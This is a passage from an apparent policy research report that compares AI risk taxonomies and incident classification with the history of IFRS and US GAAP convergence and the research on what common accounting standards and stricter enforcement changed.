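Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label 300 records of responses to incidents, using up to five of 32 labels for each record. Kappa was 0.76 overall, but the two chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of the records. Of all the labels that either person assigned, both assigned 66%. For one category, protections against conflicts of interest, kappa was just 0.17. The two worked from category names and general instructions, without the researchers' rules for borderline cases, so fuller guidance might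 have improved agreement.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the same records and agreed with each person more closely than the people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.88. Using one model throughout might therefore make classification more consistent, although the model could repeat the same errors.

The other evidence is more limited. In a test of the AI security incident taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged only five incidents and scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on an agreement index. They differed most over harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced but did not remove the differences between people using CSET's harm taxonomy, partly because people have different cultural and personal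 experiences. Abercrombie and colleagues made more than 1,000 test annotations on 39 incidents, rewriting definitions each week where people disagreed, and still expect that agreement will never be perfect.

In at least two of these tests, the people classifying had worked on the taxonomy, so outsiders would probably agree less with one another. A good deal of disagreement would probably remain even if everyone adopted one taxonomy. None of the tests compares agreement under one taxonomy with agreement under several, so it's hard to say how much a common one would help.

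Having several taxonomies may also spread the available work too thinly. The AI Incident Database hosts one taxonomy from CSET, two from MIT and another that classifies technical causes, on the grounds that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

### From a named risk to a measurement

Galdon Clavell and colleagues think that almost all of the 74 taxonomies only name risks, and that this is a more basic problem than how many taxonomies there are. They think a taxonomy that nobody can turn into an audit is useful only as a glossary.

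An auditor who tests for a risk has to decide things its name doesn't specify, such as which thresholds to use when turning results into severity scores. Eticas treats a model more strictly for revealing training data than for revealing data a user typed in, because that user has some idea of the exposure. Revealing data at a rate of 30% is enough for the highest severity if it is training data, but the rate has to reach 60% if it is user data. Two auditors who agreed on the name but not on these thresholds could give the same system different grades.

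Galdon Clavell and colleagues also complain that many lists mix different kinds of entry. "Dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" may appear side by side. An auditor would measure the outcomes, look for bias in the data as one possible cause, and perhaps recommend a change to the team, but a flat list doesn't show these different roles.

The objection is a good one, but it has exceptions. The MLCommons hazards and AIR 2024, for example, both serve as the basis for tests of models. Eticas has also run its own process in full on only a few risks in two of its categories, privacy and bias. It used a public benchmark instead of a client's system, and it describes its published thresholds as a first attempt. The objection favours neither convergence nor pluralism, because a single common list could lack tests just as easily as 74 separate ones.

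### Whether the choice of taxonomy affects harm

No published study appears to link the number of taxonomies, or an organisation's choice among them, to the harm AI systems cause. Slattery and colleagues say that partly overlapping frameworks can cause confusion and hide vulnerabilities, but their examples are company plans that lack detail or cover few risks, not accidents that a better list would have prevented. Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether the measures they collected work. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what companies and regulators reportedly did after incidents, but did not check whether they had done it or whether it reduced harm.

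A direct test would compare similar organisations that used different taxonomies, or different numbers of them, and count what went wrong at each. Public incident databases are a poor basis for this because they rely heavily on news reports, which rarely mention how a company looked for risks beforehand. A company that looks harder may also find and disclose more incidents.

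## How IFRS and US GAAP converged, and where they stopped

From 2002, the boards behind IFRS and US GAAP spent more than a decade trying to remove the differences between their rules for company accounts. They agreed on a shared standard for revenue, but after years of joint work they still adopted different ones for leases, loan losses and insurance. The comparison with AI risk taxonomies is limited, because the law requires listed companies to follow accounting standards and the differences between accounting rules can be measured in money.

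### What accounting standards do and who writes them

Investors and lenders use a company's accounts to judge what it owns, owes and earns, and many of these figures depend on the accounting method. A company that spends 10 million on developing a product could subtract all of it from this year's profit, or record part of it as an asset and spread that cost over the years in which the product sells. US rules normally require the first method, while international rules require the second for some development costs. Accounting standards set the method in advance, so that investors can compare companies and managers have less room to pick whichever makes them look best.

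The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The IFRS Foundation oversees the board and raises its money. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private American body, writes US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has legal authority over the accounts of companies that sell shares to the US public. It leaves most of the standard-writing to the FASB but decides which companies must use US GAAP.

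### From the Norwalk Agreement to the revenue standard

When the IASB began work in 2001, few countries had adopted international standards. In 2002 the EU decided to require IFRS from 2005 for all companies listed on its regulated stock exchanges, and many other countries followed. According to *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (Journal of Accountancy, 2013), by the former IASB member Paul Pacter, roughly 100 countries had converged on a single text by requiring IFRS or a word-for-word equivalent for all or most listed companies.

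The United States tried to keep its own standards but align their substance with IFRS. In the autumn of 2002 the FASB and the IASB signed the Norwalk Agreement, pledging to make their standards "fully compatible". Most people took this to mean that a company complying with US GAAP would also comply with IFRS. If one board's standard was clearly better, the other would adopt it, and if both needed improvement, the boards would write a new one together.

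In February 2006 the boards turned this pledge into a work programme. It listed smaller differences to settle by 2008 and larger subjects, including revenue and leases, for joint work. The boards saw little point in aligning two standards that both needed replacing.

At that time a foreign company listed in the United States had to file a reconciliation, which restated its profit and equity under US GAAP. In November 2007 the SEC dropped this requirement for companies using IFRS. The SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* limits the exemption to IFRS as the IASB issues them, so a company using other rules, including a locally altered version of IFRS, must still reconcile. At the end of 2008 the EU ruled that US GAAP was equivalent to IFRS for foreign companies listed in Europe. The two sides therefore came close to mutual recognition while many of their rules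 still differed.

American companies seemed likely to switch to IFRS. In a letter on the 2007 proposal, the FASB and its parent foundation said that investors would be best served if US companies moved to an improved version of IFRS. In 2008 Christopher Cox, then chair of the SEC, issued a "roadmap" under which US companies could have started switching in 2014. But SEC staff made no recommendation in the final report of their study, published in July 2012, and the SEC has not adopted IFRS for American companies since.

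The boards issued their shared revenue standard on May 28, 2014. The magazine CFO reported that year that the standard would replace more than 200 American pronouncements. Under both versions, a company records revenue as it transfers goods or services to the customer, in the amount it expects to receive. Even this standard isn't identical under the two systems. Both versions require that payment be "probable" before a company applies the standard's normal rules to a contract, but "probable" means more likely than not under IFRS, while American accountants usually take it to mean a likelihood of about 75% or more.

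Within three months of this success, the boards had gone separate ways on financial instruments and leases.

### Which projects converged

Pacter reviewed 37 topics from the boards' agreements in a table for the Journal of Accountancy's *Results of Convergence* (2013). For each topic, he asked whether the two sets of standards had converged and, separately, whether IFRS had improved. Some of his verdicts are mixed, so the numbers below are approximate.

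| State of convergence in early 2013 | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Converged, or broadly so | 11 | Measuring fair value, pay in shares |
| Partly converged | 7 | Company mergers, borrowing costs |
| Not converged | 14 | Joint ventures, pensions, research and development |
| Still in progress | 5 | Revenue, leases, loan losses, insurance |

Several of the successes came when one board adopted the other's rule. The IASB copied the American standard on fair value (the price an asset would fetch in the market) almost word for word. It also adopted the American standard on reporting by business segment, with minor changes. The FASB followed the IASB in requiring companies to restate earlier years when they choose to change an accounting policy. On earnings per share, the two sets of rules were already broadly alike and the project changed nothing.

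Many of the failures happened because the boards ran out of time or interest, not because they ultimately disagreed. In November 2010 alone they put off four projects, including one on emissions trading and one on how to distinguish debt from equity. This suggests that an agreed programme of convergence can fail because it's too long.

Pacter often answered his second question differently from his first. The two sets of standards did not converge on joint ventures, but he thought the IASB had improved IFRS by distinguishing between types of venture. The old rules on hedge accounting, which covers contracts that companies use to offset risks such as currency movements, were already substantially alike. He expected the IASB's new standard to make IFRS and US GAAP diverge, but still called it a significant improvement.

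During the 2008 crisis, the IASB converged with US GAAP on the reclassification of financial assets by letting companies move some assets out of categories that required market prices. According to Pacter, most people would say that this did not improve IFRS, though they accept that it was necessary at the time. He also thought the IASB was eroding its own improvements to the classification of financial instruments by adding categories and exceptions for the sake of convergence.

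Pacter calls these judgements subjective. He sat on the IASB until the end of 2012, believes that countries should adopt IFRS outright, and did not ask whether US GAAP had improved. But the distinction between convergence and improvement is useful for AI, since two risk taxonomies could come to share all their categories without either becoming better at helping people find risks.

### Leases, loan losses and insurance

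The two boards agreed only in part on how to account for leases. Under the old rules, a company that rented an aircraft or a shop could often leave the obligation off its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. Both boards decided that leases longer than 12 months should appear there. But they disagreed about how the cost should reduce profit, and published separate standards in early 2016, including the IASB's IFRS 16.

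Suppose a company rents a machine for three years, pays 100 at the end of each year and uses an interest rate of 5%. The payments are worth about 272 today (100/1.05 + 100/1.05² + 100/1.05³). Under both IFRS and US GAAP, the company records a debt of 272 and an asset of 272, which represents its right to use the machine.

Under IFRS 16, the company spreads the 272 evenly over three years, charging about 91 a year, and adds interest on the remaining debt. Interest is highest in the first year, when the debt is largest. Under US GAAP, if the contract is an operating lease (roughly, an ordinary rental rather than a disguised purchase), the company reports a single cost of 100 each year.

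| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 16: use of the machine | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 272.3 |
| IFRS 16: interest | 13.6 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 27.7 |
| IFRS 16: total charge | 104.4 | 100.1 | 95.5 | 300 |
| US operating lease: total charge | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The yearly totals differ by less than five, but some of the figures investors use differ by more. Operating profit excludes interest, so in the first year the lease reduces it by 91 under IFRS and by 100 under US GAAP. Many lenders look at earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, where the gap is 100 a year because that measure excludes the entire IFRS charge. An investor comparing two retailers with identical shops could easily mistake the gap for a difference in performance.

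The FASB uses the IFRS method for leases that resemble purchases, so the two boards differ only on other leases. Pacter noted that the old lease standards had broadly converged before the joint project started. The boards therefore ended up further apart on profit than they began, although investors in both systems now see companies' debts more completely.

Accounting for loan losses followed a similar course. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank could usually record a loss on a loan only after something had gone wrong, such as a missed payment. Critics said banks had recognised their losses too late, and both boards agreed that banks should set money aside for expected losses. The boards could not agree on how many years of expected losses to count when a loan is first recorded.

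Suppose a bank lends 1,000 to a borrower who has a 2% chance of defaulting in the first year and an 8% chance over the loan's whole life. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses half the loan. Ignoring discounting, a bank using IFRS sets aside 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 to cover expected losses from defaults in the first year, while one using US GAAP sets aside 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 40 to cover those over the loan's whole life.

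Under IFRS, the bank must set aside enough to cover expected losses over the loan's whole life once the risk of default rises significantly. Suppose the borrower loses its main customer a month later and its lifetime chance of default rises to 30%. Both banks must now hold 150. The IFRS bank takes a loss of 140 and the American bank a loss of 110, because the IFRS bank had set aside less at first.

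Each board had a reasonable case. The IASB argued that banks charge interest to cover the losses they expect on a new loan, so recording all of those losses on the first day would show the cost before the income meant to cover it. The FASB worked with the IASB on a joint model until 2012, then abandoned it after American commenters said it would be hard to understand, apply and audit. The FASB's own method needs no judgement about when risk has risen significantly, and it gives investors an earlier warning.

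The boards agreed on scope but differed on measurement, to use the terms Berg and colleagues applied to ESG ratings. Two AI auditors could likewise agree to report a system's expected harm but measure it differently, if one estimated harm over the next year and the other over the system's whole life.

IFRS had no full standard for insurance and allowed a wide range of national practices, so Pacter expected almost any common method to be a significant improvement. The United States already had detailed rules, which the FASB chose in 2014 to amend rather than replace. The IASB issued its own standard, IFRS 17, in 2017.

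### Why the boards parted

The people involved gave CFO magazine competing explanations. Cox, who had promoted IFRS as SEC chair, had changed his mind by 2014. He said the IASB had been aloof and insensitive to American criticism, and the FASB had become too anxious to please it. Hans Hoogervorst, the IASB's chair, blamed the arrangement itself, saying that independent boards with different imperatives have "a nasty habit of reaching different conclusions". Russell Golden, the FASB's chair, said differences in business, law and regulation would inevitably lead to some differences in standards.

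Cox and Hoogervorst were both defending their own records, but Hoogervorst's explanation fits the evidence better. Poor relations between the boards would not explain why they agreed on revenue but not on leases.

Most American companies also had little to gain from a complete switch. Emre Carr, an economist who had worked on the question at the SEC, told CFO that only large global companies favoured IFRS, because their foreign subsidiaries already used it. A company that did business mainly at home would have had to pay for new systems and rewritten contracts. In the terms of the network model, most American firms benefited from sharing a standard with other American firms, which already used US GAAP.

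The split also created extra work for some companies. Lisa Filomia-Aktas of Ernst & Young said that some American multinationals had 40 or 50 subsidiaries reporting under IFRS and would need a separate process to classify financial instruments in each country. There were too few of these companies to determine the outcome.

Tax law gave some US companies another reason to resist IFRS. A company that values its inventory as if it sold the newest items first usually pays less tax when prices rise. US law allows this method for tax only if the company also uses it in its accounts, which IFRS forbids. Moving to IFRS would therefore have raised these companies' tax bills unless Congress changed the law. US companies and auditors also face frequent shareholder lawsuits, so they have reason to prefer detailed rules they can show they followed.

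The IASB and the FASB had to satisfy different authorities. The IASB's standards become law in the EU only after the EU endorses them, and in 2004 the EU endorsed the standard on financial instruments with some passages removed. If the IASB ignored European objections, it could end up with a European version of IFRS, which would defeat the board's purpose. The FASB had to satisfy the SEC and, at times, Congress.

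The 2008 crisis increased this pressure. As markets fell, European governments pressed the IASB to let banks stop valuing some assets at market prices. In October 2008 the board made this change, which Pacter later listed under reclassification, without its usual public consultation. The following spring, the FASB relaxed its own guidance on market prices after members of Congress pressed it to.

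The crisis also put the boards on different timetables. According to Pacter, the IASB issued its new rules for financial assets in 2009 and for liabilities in 2010, while the FASB proposed to value all financial instruments at market prices and then switched to a mixed approach. By then the IASB had published a different mixed approach.

Support at the SEC had also weakened. Carr thought that Cox's successor, Mary Schapiro, was less keen on IFRS, and that staff felt pressed to offer IFRS supporters something short of a firm commitment. The staff proposed "condorsement", under which the FASB would bring US GAAP closer to IFRS for five to seven years and then decide whether to endorse each new international standard. The SEC did not adopt it.

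Writers of AI standards may face similar divisions. NIST and the European bodies that write standards for the EU AI Act answer to different governments, and each would find it hard to accept a joint text that its own authorities disliked. A shared vocabulary of risks should be easier to agree on than a shared standard, because the choice of terms would not directly affect anyone's profit or tax bill.

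### The possible review of the 2007 decision

The SEC's 2007 decision to drop reconciliation stood for almost two decades, even though the boards did not finish converging. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, put it in doubt by warning that the SEC might review it if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", according to Soyoung Ho's *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*. Atkins had voted for the decision as a commissioner, and the SEC had said then that the IASB's funding and governance were important to it.

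Atkins complained about the IASB's sister board, which the IFRS Foundation created in 2021 to write standards on climate and other sustainability reporting. He said that this expansion must not divert the Foundation from funding the IASB. The Foundation replied that it funds the two boards independently, but it was short of money for accounting standards. Only about a quarter of the jurisdictions that use IFRS contribute to the cost, according to Denise Lugo (2026) in *Outlook 2026*.

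Some Americans want reconciliation back whatever happens to the funding. Ho quotes Jack Ciesielski, an accounting analyst, who argues that reconciliations showed how far apart the two sets of standards were in practice, and that the boards could reduce the differences more efficiently if they had those figures again. This is a good argument, since the boards lost a regular measure of their progress after 2007. But many companies would bear the cost. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025) puts the market value of US-listed foreign companies at over $14 trillion, about three quarters of it in companies that use IFRS.

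The SEC remains open to convergence. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said at a conference in December 2025 that he wanted as much of it as possible, according to Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards*. One of his staff warned at the same conference of a "serious risk of fragmentation" if nobody solved the international boards' funding problems.

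In March 2026 the trustees of the IFRS Foundation (2026) said they would seek contributions from every jurisdiction that uses IFRS. In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced a five-year plan to assess each board's funding separately and to seek money from financial firms that benefit from the standards. The IASB may draw on its reserves while the Foundation carries out the plan, and the trustees expect to shrink each board to ten members from 2028. The plan addresses Atkins's point about separate funding, but the IASB does not yet have the stable income he asked for, since it may need to use its reserves.

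A second SEC review, of the definition of a foreign private issuer, could affect more companies. A foreign private issuer is broadly a non-US company that is not mostly owned and run by Americans, and only these companies may use IFRS in their American filings. Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime* explains that the SEC is worried about companies that trade almost entirely in the United States and face little regulation elsewhere, many of them based in mainland China and incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A company that lost the status would have to prepare full accounts under US GAAP, which is much more work than a reconciliation.

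One option would require a minimum share of trading to take place outside the United States. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A reassessment of the foreign private issuer definition* reports that, by the SEC's estimates, more than half of current foreign private issuers would lose that status even if the minimum were 1%. Another option is a formal system of mutual recognition with selected countries. The SEC's 2026 agenda scheduled a proposal for October, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC's 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026). Major SEC rules usually take 18 to 24 months to complete after they are proposed.

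Some researchers doubt that the remaining differences do much harm. David Koo of George Mason University, who co-wrote a 2025 study of the two systems, says in Treasury Today's *A knowledge GAAP?* (2026) that the boards still learn from each other and that having two frameworks may even be a net benefit. The article reports that the differences seem to have peaked before 2012 and that IFRS kept spreading without the United States. By 2022, more than three quarters of firms outside North America used IFRS, up from 53% in 2011.

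## What common accounting standards changed, and what enforcement changed

Adopting IFRS could greatly change a company's reported results. For the 2005 financial year, the phone company Vodafone reported a profit of £6.5 billion under IFRS and a loss of £6.9 billion under the old British rules. Most of the gap came from the treatment of goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for another company beyond the value of its identifiable assets. De George, Li and Shivakumar (2016) give this example in *A review of the IFRS adoption literature*, which covers more than a decade of research on the effects of the switch.

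Some countries adopted IFRS and began checking companies' accounts more strictly at about the same time, and much of this research tries to separate the effects of the two changes. Anyone studying the effects of a common AI risk taxonomy will face the same problem.

### Liquidity after the switch to IFRS

Many of the studies look at market liquidity, which is how cheaply and easily investors can trade a company's shares. One measure is the bid-ask spread. If a dealer buys a share at 9.95 and sells it at 10.05, the spread is 1%. Dealers set wider spreads when they fear that the other trader knows something about the company that they don't. Better accounts should reduce that fear, so the spread should narrow.

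*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) compared more than 3,100 companies that had to adopt IFRS, across 26 countries, with companies not yet using it, most of which were in countries that did not require or allow it. The adopters' bid-ask spreads narrowed by 6% and their total trading costs fell by 3%, relative to typical levels before the switch.

The researchers warned against crediting these gains solely, or even mainly, to IFRS. The gains appeared only in countries where enforcement was strict and companies had good reasons to be open with investors. Companies that had already chosen IFRS gained more than the others when it became compulsory, although their own rules had not changed. One possible reason is that investors could now compare them with more firms, but the researchers found no statistical support for this. The gains were also smaller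 in what they considered their cleanest test, which followed liquidity month by month as the first IFRS accounts came out.

### Separating the rules from the enforcement

The EU regulation that introduced IFRS required member states to take appropriate measures to enforce it, but let them choose the measures. Some countries set up new inspection systems and others did not. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, used this difference to separate the effects of IFRS from those of enforcement. They surveyed regulators and accountants to find out when each country had substantially strengthened enforcement, then tracked quarterly liquidity in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009.

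Five countries strengthened enforcement as IFRS took effect: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Norway, which is outside the EU but applies its financial market rules. The British review panel used to wait for complaints. By April 2005 it was choosing accounts to inspect by risk and at random, and it later reviewed 200 to 300 reports a year. Germany created a panel that reviewed about 130 companies in each of its first two years. The panel found errors in about a third of them and published its findings, and share prices reacted.

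Christensen and colleagues could then compare companies that met new rules, new enforcement or both.

| Companies | New rules | New enforcement | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to IFRS in the five countries | Yes | Yes | Rose 18–23% |
| Already using IFRS in the five countries | No | Yes | Rose by a similar amount |
| Switching to IFRS elsewhere | Yes | No | No clear change |
| In IFRS countries that changed enforcement at another time, such as Sweden | No | Yes | Rose about 16% |
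| In Japan, which had not adopted IFRS | No | Yes | Rose about 15% |

Companies that switched to IFRS elsewhere did not gain, while companies already using IFRS did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the new rules had caused the gains. The companies already using IFRS are especially informative because they traded in the same markets and faced the same inspectors as the companies that switched. If rules and enforcement had each contributed, the companies that switched should have gained more, but there was no significant difference between the two groups.

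Something else that happened in the five countries in 2005 might have caused the gains. To check this, the researchers used differences in when companies end their financial years. Two companies in one country could publish their first IFRS accounts six months apart, so an event that affected the whole market at once could not explain gains that began with each company's own first IFRS accounts.

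The five countries also have strong legal systems, and IFRS might work only in such places, but companies in other countries with good regulators generally showed no clear gain. Australia is an example, although its enforcement had long resembled Britain's. Among the five, the gains were generally larger where the old national rules had been closer to IFRS. If the rules were responsible, the gains should have been smaller there, though five countries are too few to prove much.

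Trading costs fell by an average of between $0.35 million and $1.5 million a year for each company, depending on the measure. Christensen and colleagues did not compare these savings with the cost of the inspections or of the switch to IFRS. They also had to judge which changes in enforcement were substantial, and other reforms may have accompanied those changes. Germany, for instance, tightened its auditing rules in the same year.

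### Objections and later evidence

Mary Barth and Doron Israeli objected that the evidence lacked the ideal comparison group, which would be companies in the five countries that faced the new inspectors while keeping their old national rules. Almost every company that faced the new enforcement was using IFRS, whether it had just switched or had done so years before, so IFRS might have been necessary for the enforcement to work. Some companies did keep their national rules, and their liquidity did not improve, but the new inspectors had apparently not targeted them.

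Japan comes closest to a test of enforcement alone, since it strengthened enforcement without adopting IFRS. But De George and colleagues point out that Japan was also cleaning up its banks' bad loans in those years, which could have affected its markets. They think researchers may never be able to separate the effects of IFRS and enforcement with data, and suggest treating IFRS adoption as a package that includes the changes in enforcement.

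Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, have since found evidence that the rules did have some effect. They first reproduced the 2013 results using the same method, which can be biased because it sometimes compares companies that have just switched with others that switched earlier and may still be adjusting. They therefore looked at only six quarters and compared companies that published their first IFRS accounts in early 2006 with companies that had not yet done so.

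On this test, estimated trading costs fell by 41% in the five countries and by 19% in the other EU countries. A broader measure of liquidity improved by 18% and 11%, respectively. The most informative result is a 9% fall in trading costs in EU countries that had weaker regulators and had not strengthened enforcement, because stricter inspection is unlikely to explain it. Companies outside the EU did not gain on average. Across all countries, the companies whose shares were hardest to trade gained the most.

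This weakens the claim that the new rules did almost nothing, but the gains were still roughly twice as large where enforcement had also changed. The new method also has a limit, because companies that end their financial years in December may differ in other ways from those that end them later. The common rules seem to have helped somewhat in parts of Europe, and stricter checking probably helped more.

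### Whether accounts became more comparable

One of the EU's stated aims for IFRS was to make accounts comparable, meaning that similar transactions produce similar figures and different transactions produce different ones. To measure comparability, researchers often estimate how each of two companies' reported earnings respond to events that move its share price. They then check how much the two companies' reported earnings would differ for the same event.

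The results De George and colleagues review are mixed. One team found that IFRS made companies' accounts more comparable with those of similar American companies. Another found that the earnings of adopters in different countries moved together more closely but became less comparable on the measure just described. A study of 17 European countries found that companies in the same industry came to look more alike, while companies in different industries looked no more different than before. Comparability requires both, since investors need to see real differences as well as similarities.

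Stefano Cascino and Joachim Gassen found that German and Italian companies that complied better with IFRS had more comparable accounts. They also found that listed companies became less comparable with domestic private companies, which kept the national rules. A worldwide AI risk taxonomy could similarly make a hospital's AI reports easier to compare with those of a foreign hospital, but harder to compare with its own reports on other patient safety problems.

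Investors behaved as if comparability had improved. Foreign mutual funds bought more shares in countries that applied IFRS credibly. A company's share price also responded more to the results of a foreign industry leader when both used IFRS, but only if the leader came from a country with strict enforcement. De George and colleagues caution that investors would also respond more if accounts had become more informative but no more comparable. They conclude that harmonising the rules does not by itself make accounts fully comparable.

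### What happened to contracts

Lenders use accounts differently from share investors. Loan contracts often contain covenants, promises that protect the lender. For example, a borrower might promise to keep its debts below three times its annual profit, and the lender could renegotiate the loan if the borrower broke that promise. Ray Ball, Xi Li and Lakshmanan Shivakumar studied new loans and bonds in 22 countries that adopted IFRS and 21 that did not. After adoption, contracts relied less on covenants that use accounting figures and more on other kinds.

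They attribute this to IFRS's greater use of market values, which can change for reasons unrelated to a borrower's ability to repay, and to the room IFRS gives managers for judgement. Others think that better accounts made covenants less necessary, but that would not explain why lenders added covenants of other kinds. The finding needs some caution, because Li and Shivakumar also co-wrote the 2016 review, and because databases record covenants for only about 10% of international debt.

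Studies of borrowing costs conflict. One found that interest rates on large bank loans rose by 0.24 percentage points for companies that had to adopt IFRS. Another found that borrowing through bonds became cheaper while the cost of bank loans did not change. In Britain, companies tied chief executives' pay to earnings less often after the switch. De George and colleagues conclude that a standard that helps investors value shares may not be the best one for lending or for supervising managers. The same difficulty applies to a common AI risk taxonomy, since a list that suits regulators may suit software developers badly.

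### The case for letting standards compete

If a common standard serves some users better than others, it might make sense to keep several and let companies choose. Sunder and Dye (2001), in *Why Not Allow the FASB and IASB Standards to Compete*, examined a plan to let each American company report under either US or international rules. A company would have to label its accounts clearly and adopt one set in full, so that it could not pick the most flattering rules from each.

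Supporters of the plan expected the two boards to write more efficient rules if companies could switch between them. They thought that competition would protect the boards from interest groups, and that different kinds of company could use the standards that suited them. They also thought a company picking the stricter rules would show investors that it had little to hide.

Other researchers have supported competition or doubted the case for a single standard. S. P. Kothari, Karthik Ramanna and Douglas Skinner argued in 2010 that competition between the boards would produce better American rules than convergence. Sweeney (2009), in *IFRS Why Global Standards Are Bad For America*, had already counted Ramanna among a growing number of leading academics opposed to a single global set of standards. In *A Perspective on the SEC's Proposal to Accept Financial Statements*, Moehrle, Jamal, Sunder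 and colleagues were sceptical of attempts to rank the two sets by quality. If nobody can show which set is better, abolishing one is harder to justify.

The main reply is that an investor comparing two companies would have to understand both sets of rules and adjust for the differences. In Chief Executive's *In Search of a New Financial Order*, the FASB said that many informed observers expected a free choice to add only confusion and costs. In 1999, the FASB had described its ideal as a single set of high-quality standards written by an independent body.

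Critics of competition also fear a race to the bottom, in which some managers choose the standard that best hides bad news and a board might loosen its rules to keep its users. The IASB came close to this in the 2008 crisis, when it let companies reclassify some assets after the EU demanded a "level playing field" with US rules. De George and colleagues cite a study of 98 banks, which found that analysts became worse at forecasting the earnings of banks that used this option in the first year. But companies had not threatened to switch to US rules. The pressure came from governments, which could also put pressure on a board with no rival.

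### Where companies could choose

Companies listed on Germany's New Market, a section of the Frankfurt stock exchange, had to use either US GAAP or the international standards, then called IAS. About half chose each. They otherwise faced the same disclosure rules and enforcement, so comparing the two groups was a direct test of whether the choice of standard mattered. Leuz (2003), in *IAS Versus U.S. GAAP*, compared their bid-ask spreads and how often their shares changed hands. The differences were small and statistically insignificant, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Parlez Vous U.S. GAAP IAS Oh Never Mind*. In an earlier version of the study, *IAS versus US GAAP* (2000), Leuz thought the differences probably reflected the kind of company rather than its choice of standard.

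These results are evidence against the idea that one of the two rulebooks was clearly better for investors. They are weaker evidence about the effects of competition between rulebooks, because Leuz compared two groups within one market. If having two rulebooks had confused investors and made all the shares harder to trade, his comparison would not have shown it. It also could not show whether the boards would gradually loosen their rules to attract companies. The sample was mainly young, fast-growing firms, whose value depends more on their prospects than on their past accounts.

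Companies under the same enforcement did not follow the rules equally well. Glaum and Street (2003), in *Compliance with Disclosure Requirements at Germany's New Market*, checked the 2000 accounts of 200 of the companies, half using IAS and half using US GAAP. On average, companies made 83.7% of the disclosures their rules required, but one made only 41.6%. Those using IAS complied significantly less. Investors could therefore learn less from a company's choice of standards than they might have supposed.

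Later evidence from Germany is less favourable to IFRS. De George and colleagues report a study of 150 high-tech firms that had to move from US GAAP to IFRS in 2005. Afterwards, managers seemed to manipulate earnings more, and their companies recognised losses more slowly.

The United States has partly tested how investors manage with two sets of accounting standards. Since 2007, the SEC has let foreign companies report under IFRS without reconciling their accounts to US standards. A comparison of 78 such companies with 162 other foreign companies found no harm to liquidity, analysts' forecasts or the cost of raising money. Another study found that the companies' share prices rose on news of the change, which suggests that investors valued the savings more than the lost information. But an earlier study had found that the reconciliations affected trading in companies with few institutional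 investors, so small investors may have lost information that professionals did not need.

### Why wide adoption is weak evidence of quality

Supporters of IFRS often point out that more than 100 countries use it. Karthik Ramanna and Ewa Sletten found that a country is more likely to adopt it when its close economic partners already have. De George and colleagues describe adoption as self-reinforcing for this reason. If a country's companies raise money mostly from neighbours that use IFRS, switching saves those investors from learning another set of rules. This can make the switch worthwhile even if the country's old rules were slightly better.

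Because of this network benefit, each new country has more reason to adopt IFRS whatever its quality, so its decision is weaker evidence that the standards are good. The EU also brought in all its member states with a single decision. Ramanna and Sletten's explanation accounts for only part of the spread of IFRS, so countries may also have cared about quality, but we cannot infer how much from the number of adopters.

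Hans Christensen asked why, if IFRS brought the large benefits that some studies reported, so few companies adopted it when they were free to. Before 2000, almost all the companies that adopted it voluntarily were in the EU, which had already signalled that it would make IFRS compulsory. He concluded that the reported benefits were mostly due to the kind of company that volunteered, rather than to IFRS itself.

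The same caution applies to AI. A supplier may seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because its customers recognise it, so a growing number of certificates would show that the standard is useful for business, but not that certified companies have safer systems.

### How far the likeness to AI risk holds

Researchers could study IFRS this way only because accounting met conditions that AI risk meets in part. Accounts express everything in money, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much Vodafone's profit differs under two sets of rules. Privacy leaks, discrimination and the loss of human control have no common unit. Some AI tests produce numbers, such as the share of doctored CVs that fool a recruitment tool, but combining these with a measure of bias requires deciding how much each one matters.

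Germany's panel was new, but it could draw on an accounting profession trained to compare a company's accounts with written rules. An AI inspector would often have to test the system itself, using methods that are still new. The EU's AI Act provides for enforcement, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

Outcomes are also harder to observe for AI risks. Listed companies publish accounts every year and their shares trade daily, which gave Christensen and colleagues more than 600,000 quarterly observations. AI incident databases are much less complete, and some of the most serious risks on the lists have not yet caused any recorded harm, so a researcher could not track them from quarter to quarter.

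Common rules could matter more for AI than they did for accounting, because every country in the IFRS studies already had accounting rules. Some, including Britain and the Netherlands, had rules close to IFRS, so the studies measured what happened when one working set of rules replaced another. Japan could benefit from stricter enforcement because it had rules to enforce. For many uses of AI, inspectors have no detailed requirements to check, so a first agreed standard might achieve more than IFRS did. That standard would not have to be the same in every country, though, since Japan was enforcing its own rules.

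The method of comparison applies to AI more easily than the results do. Suppose a government adopts a common AI risk framework and starts inspecting developers in the same year, and incidents then fall. The fall alone would not show whether the framework or the inspections caused it. A better test would follow developers that were already using the framework, as Christensen and colleagues followed companies already using IFRS. If those developers' incidents fell as much as everyone else's, the inspections would be the more likely cause.

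## How information-security crosswalks work and where they mislead

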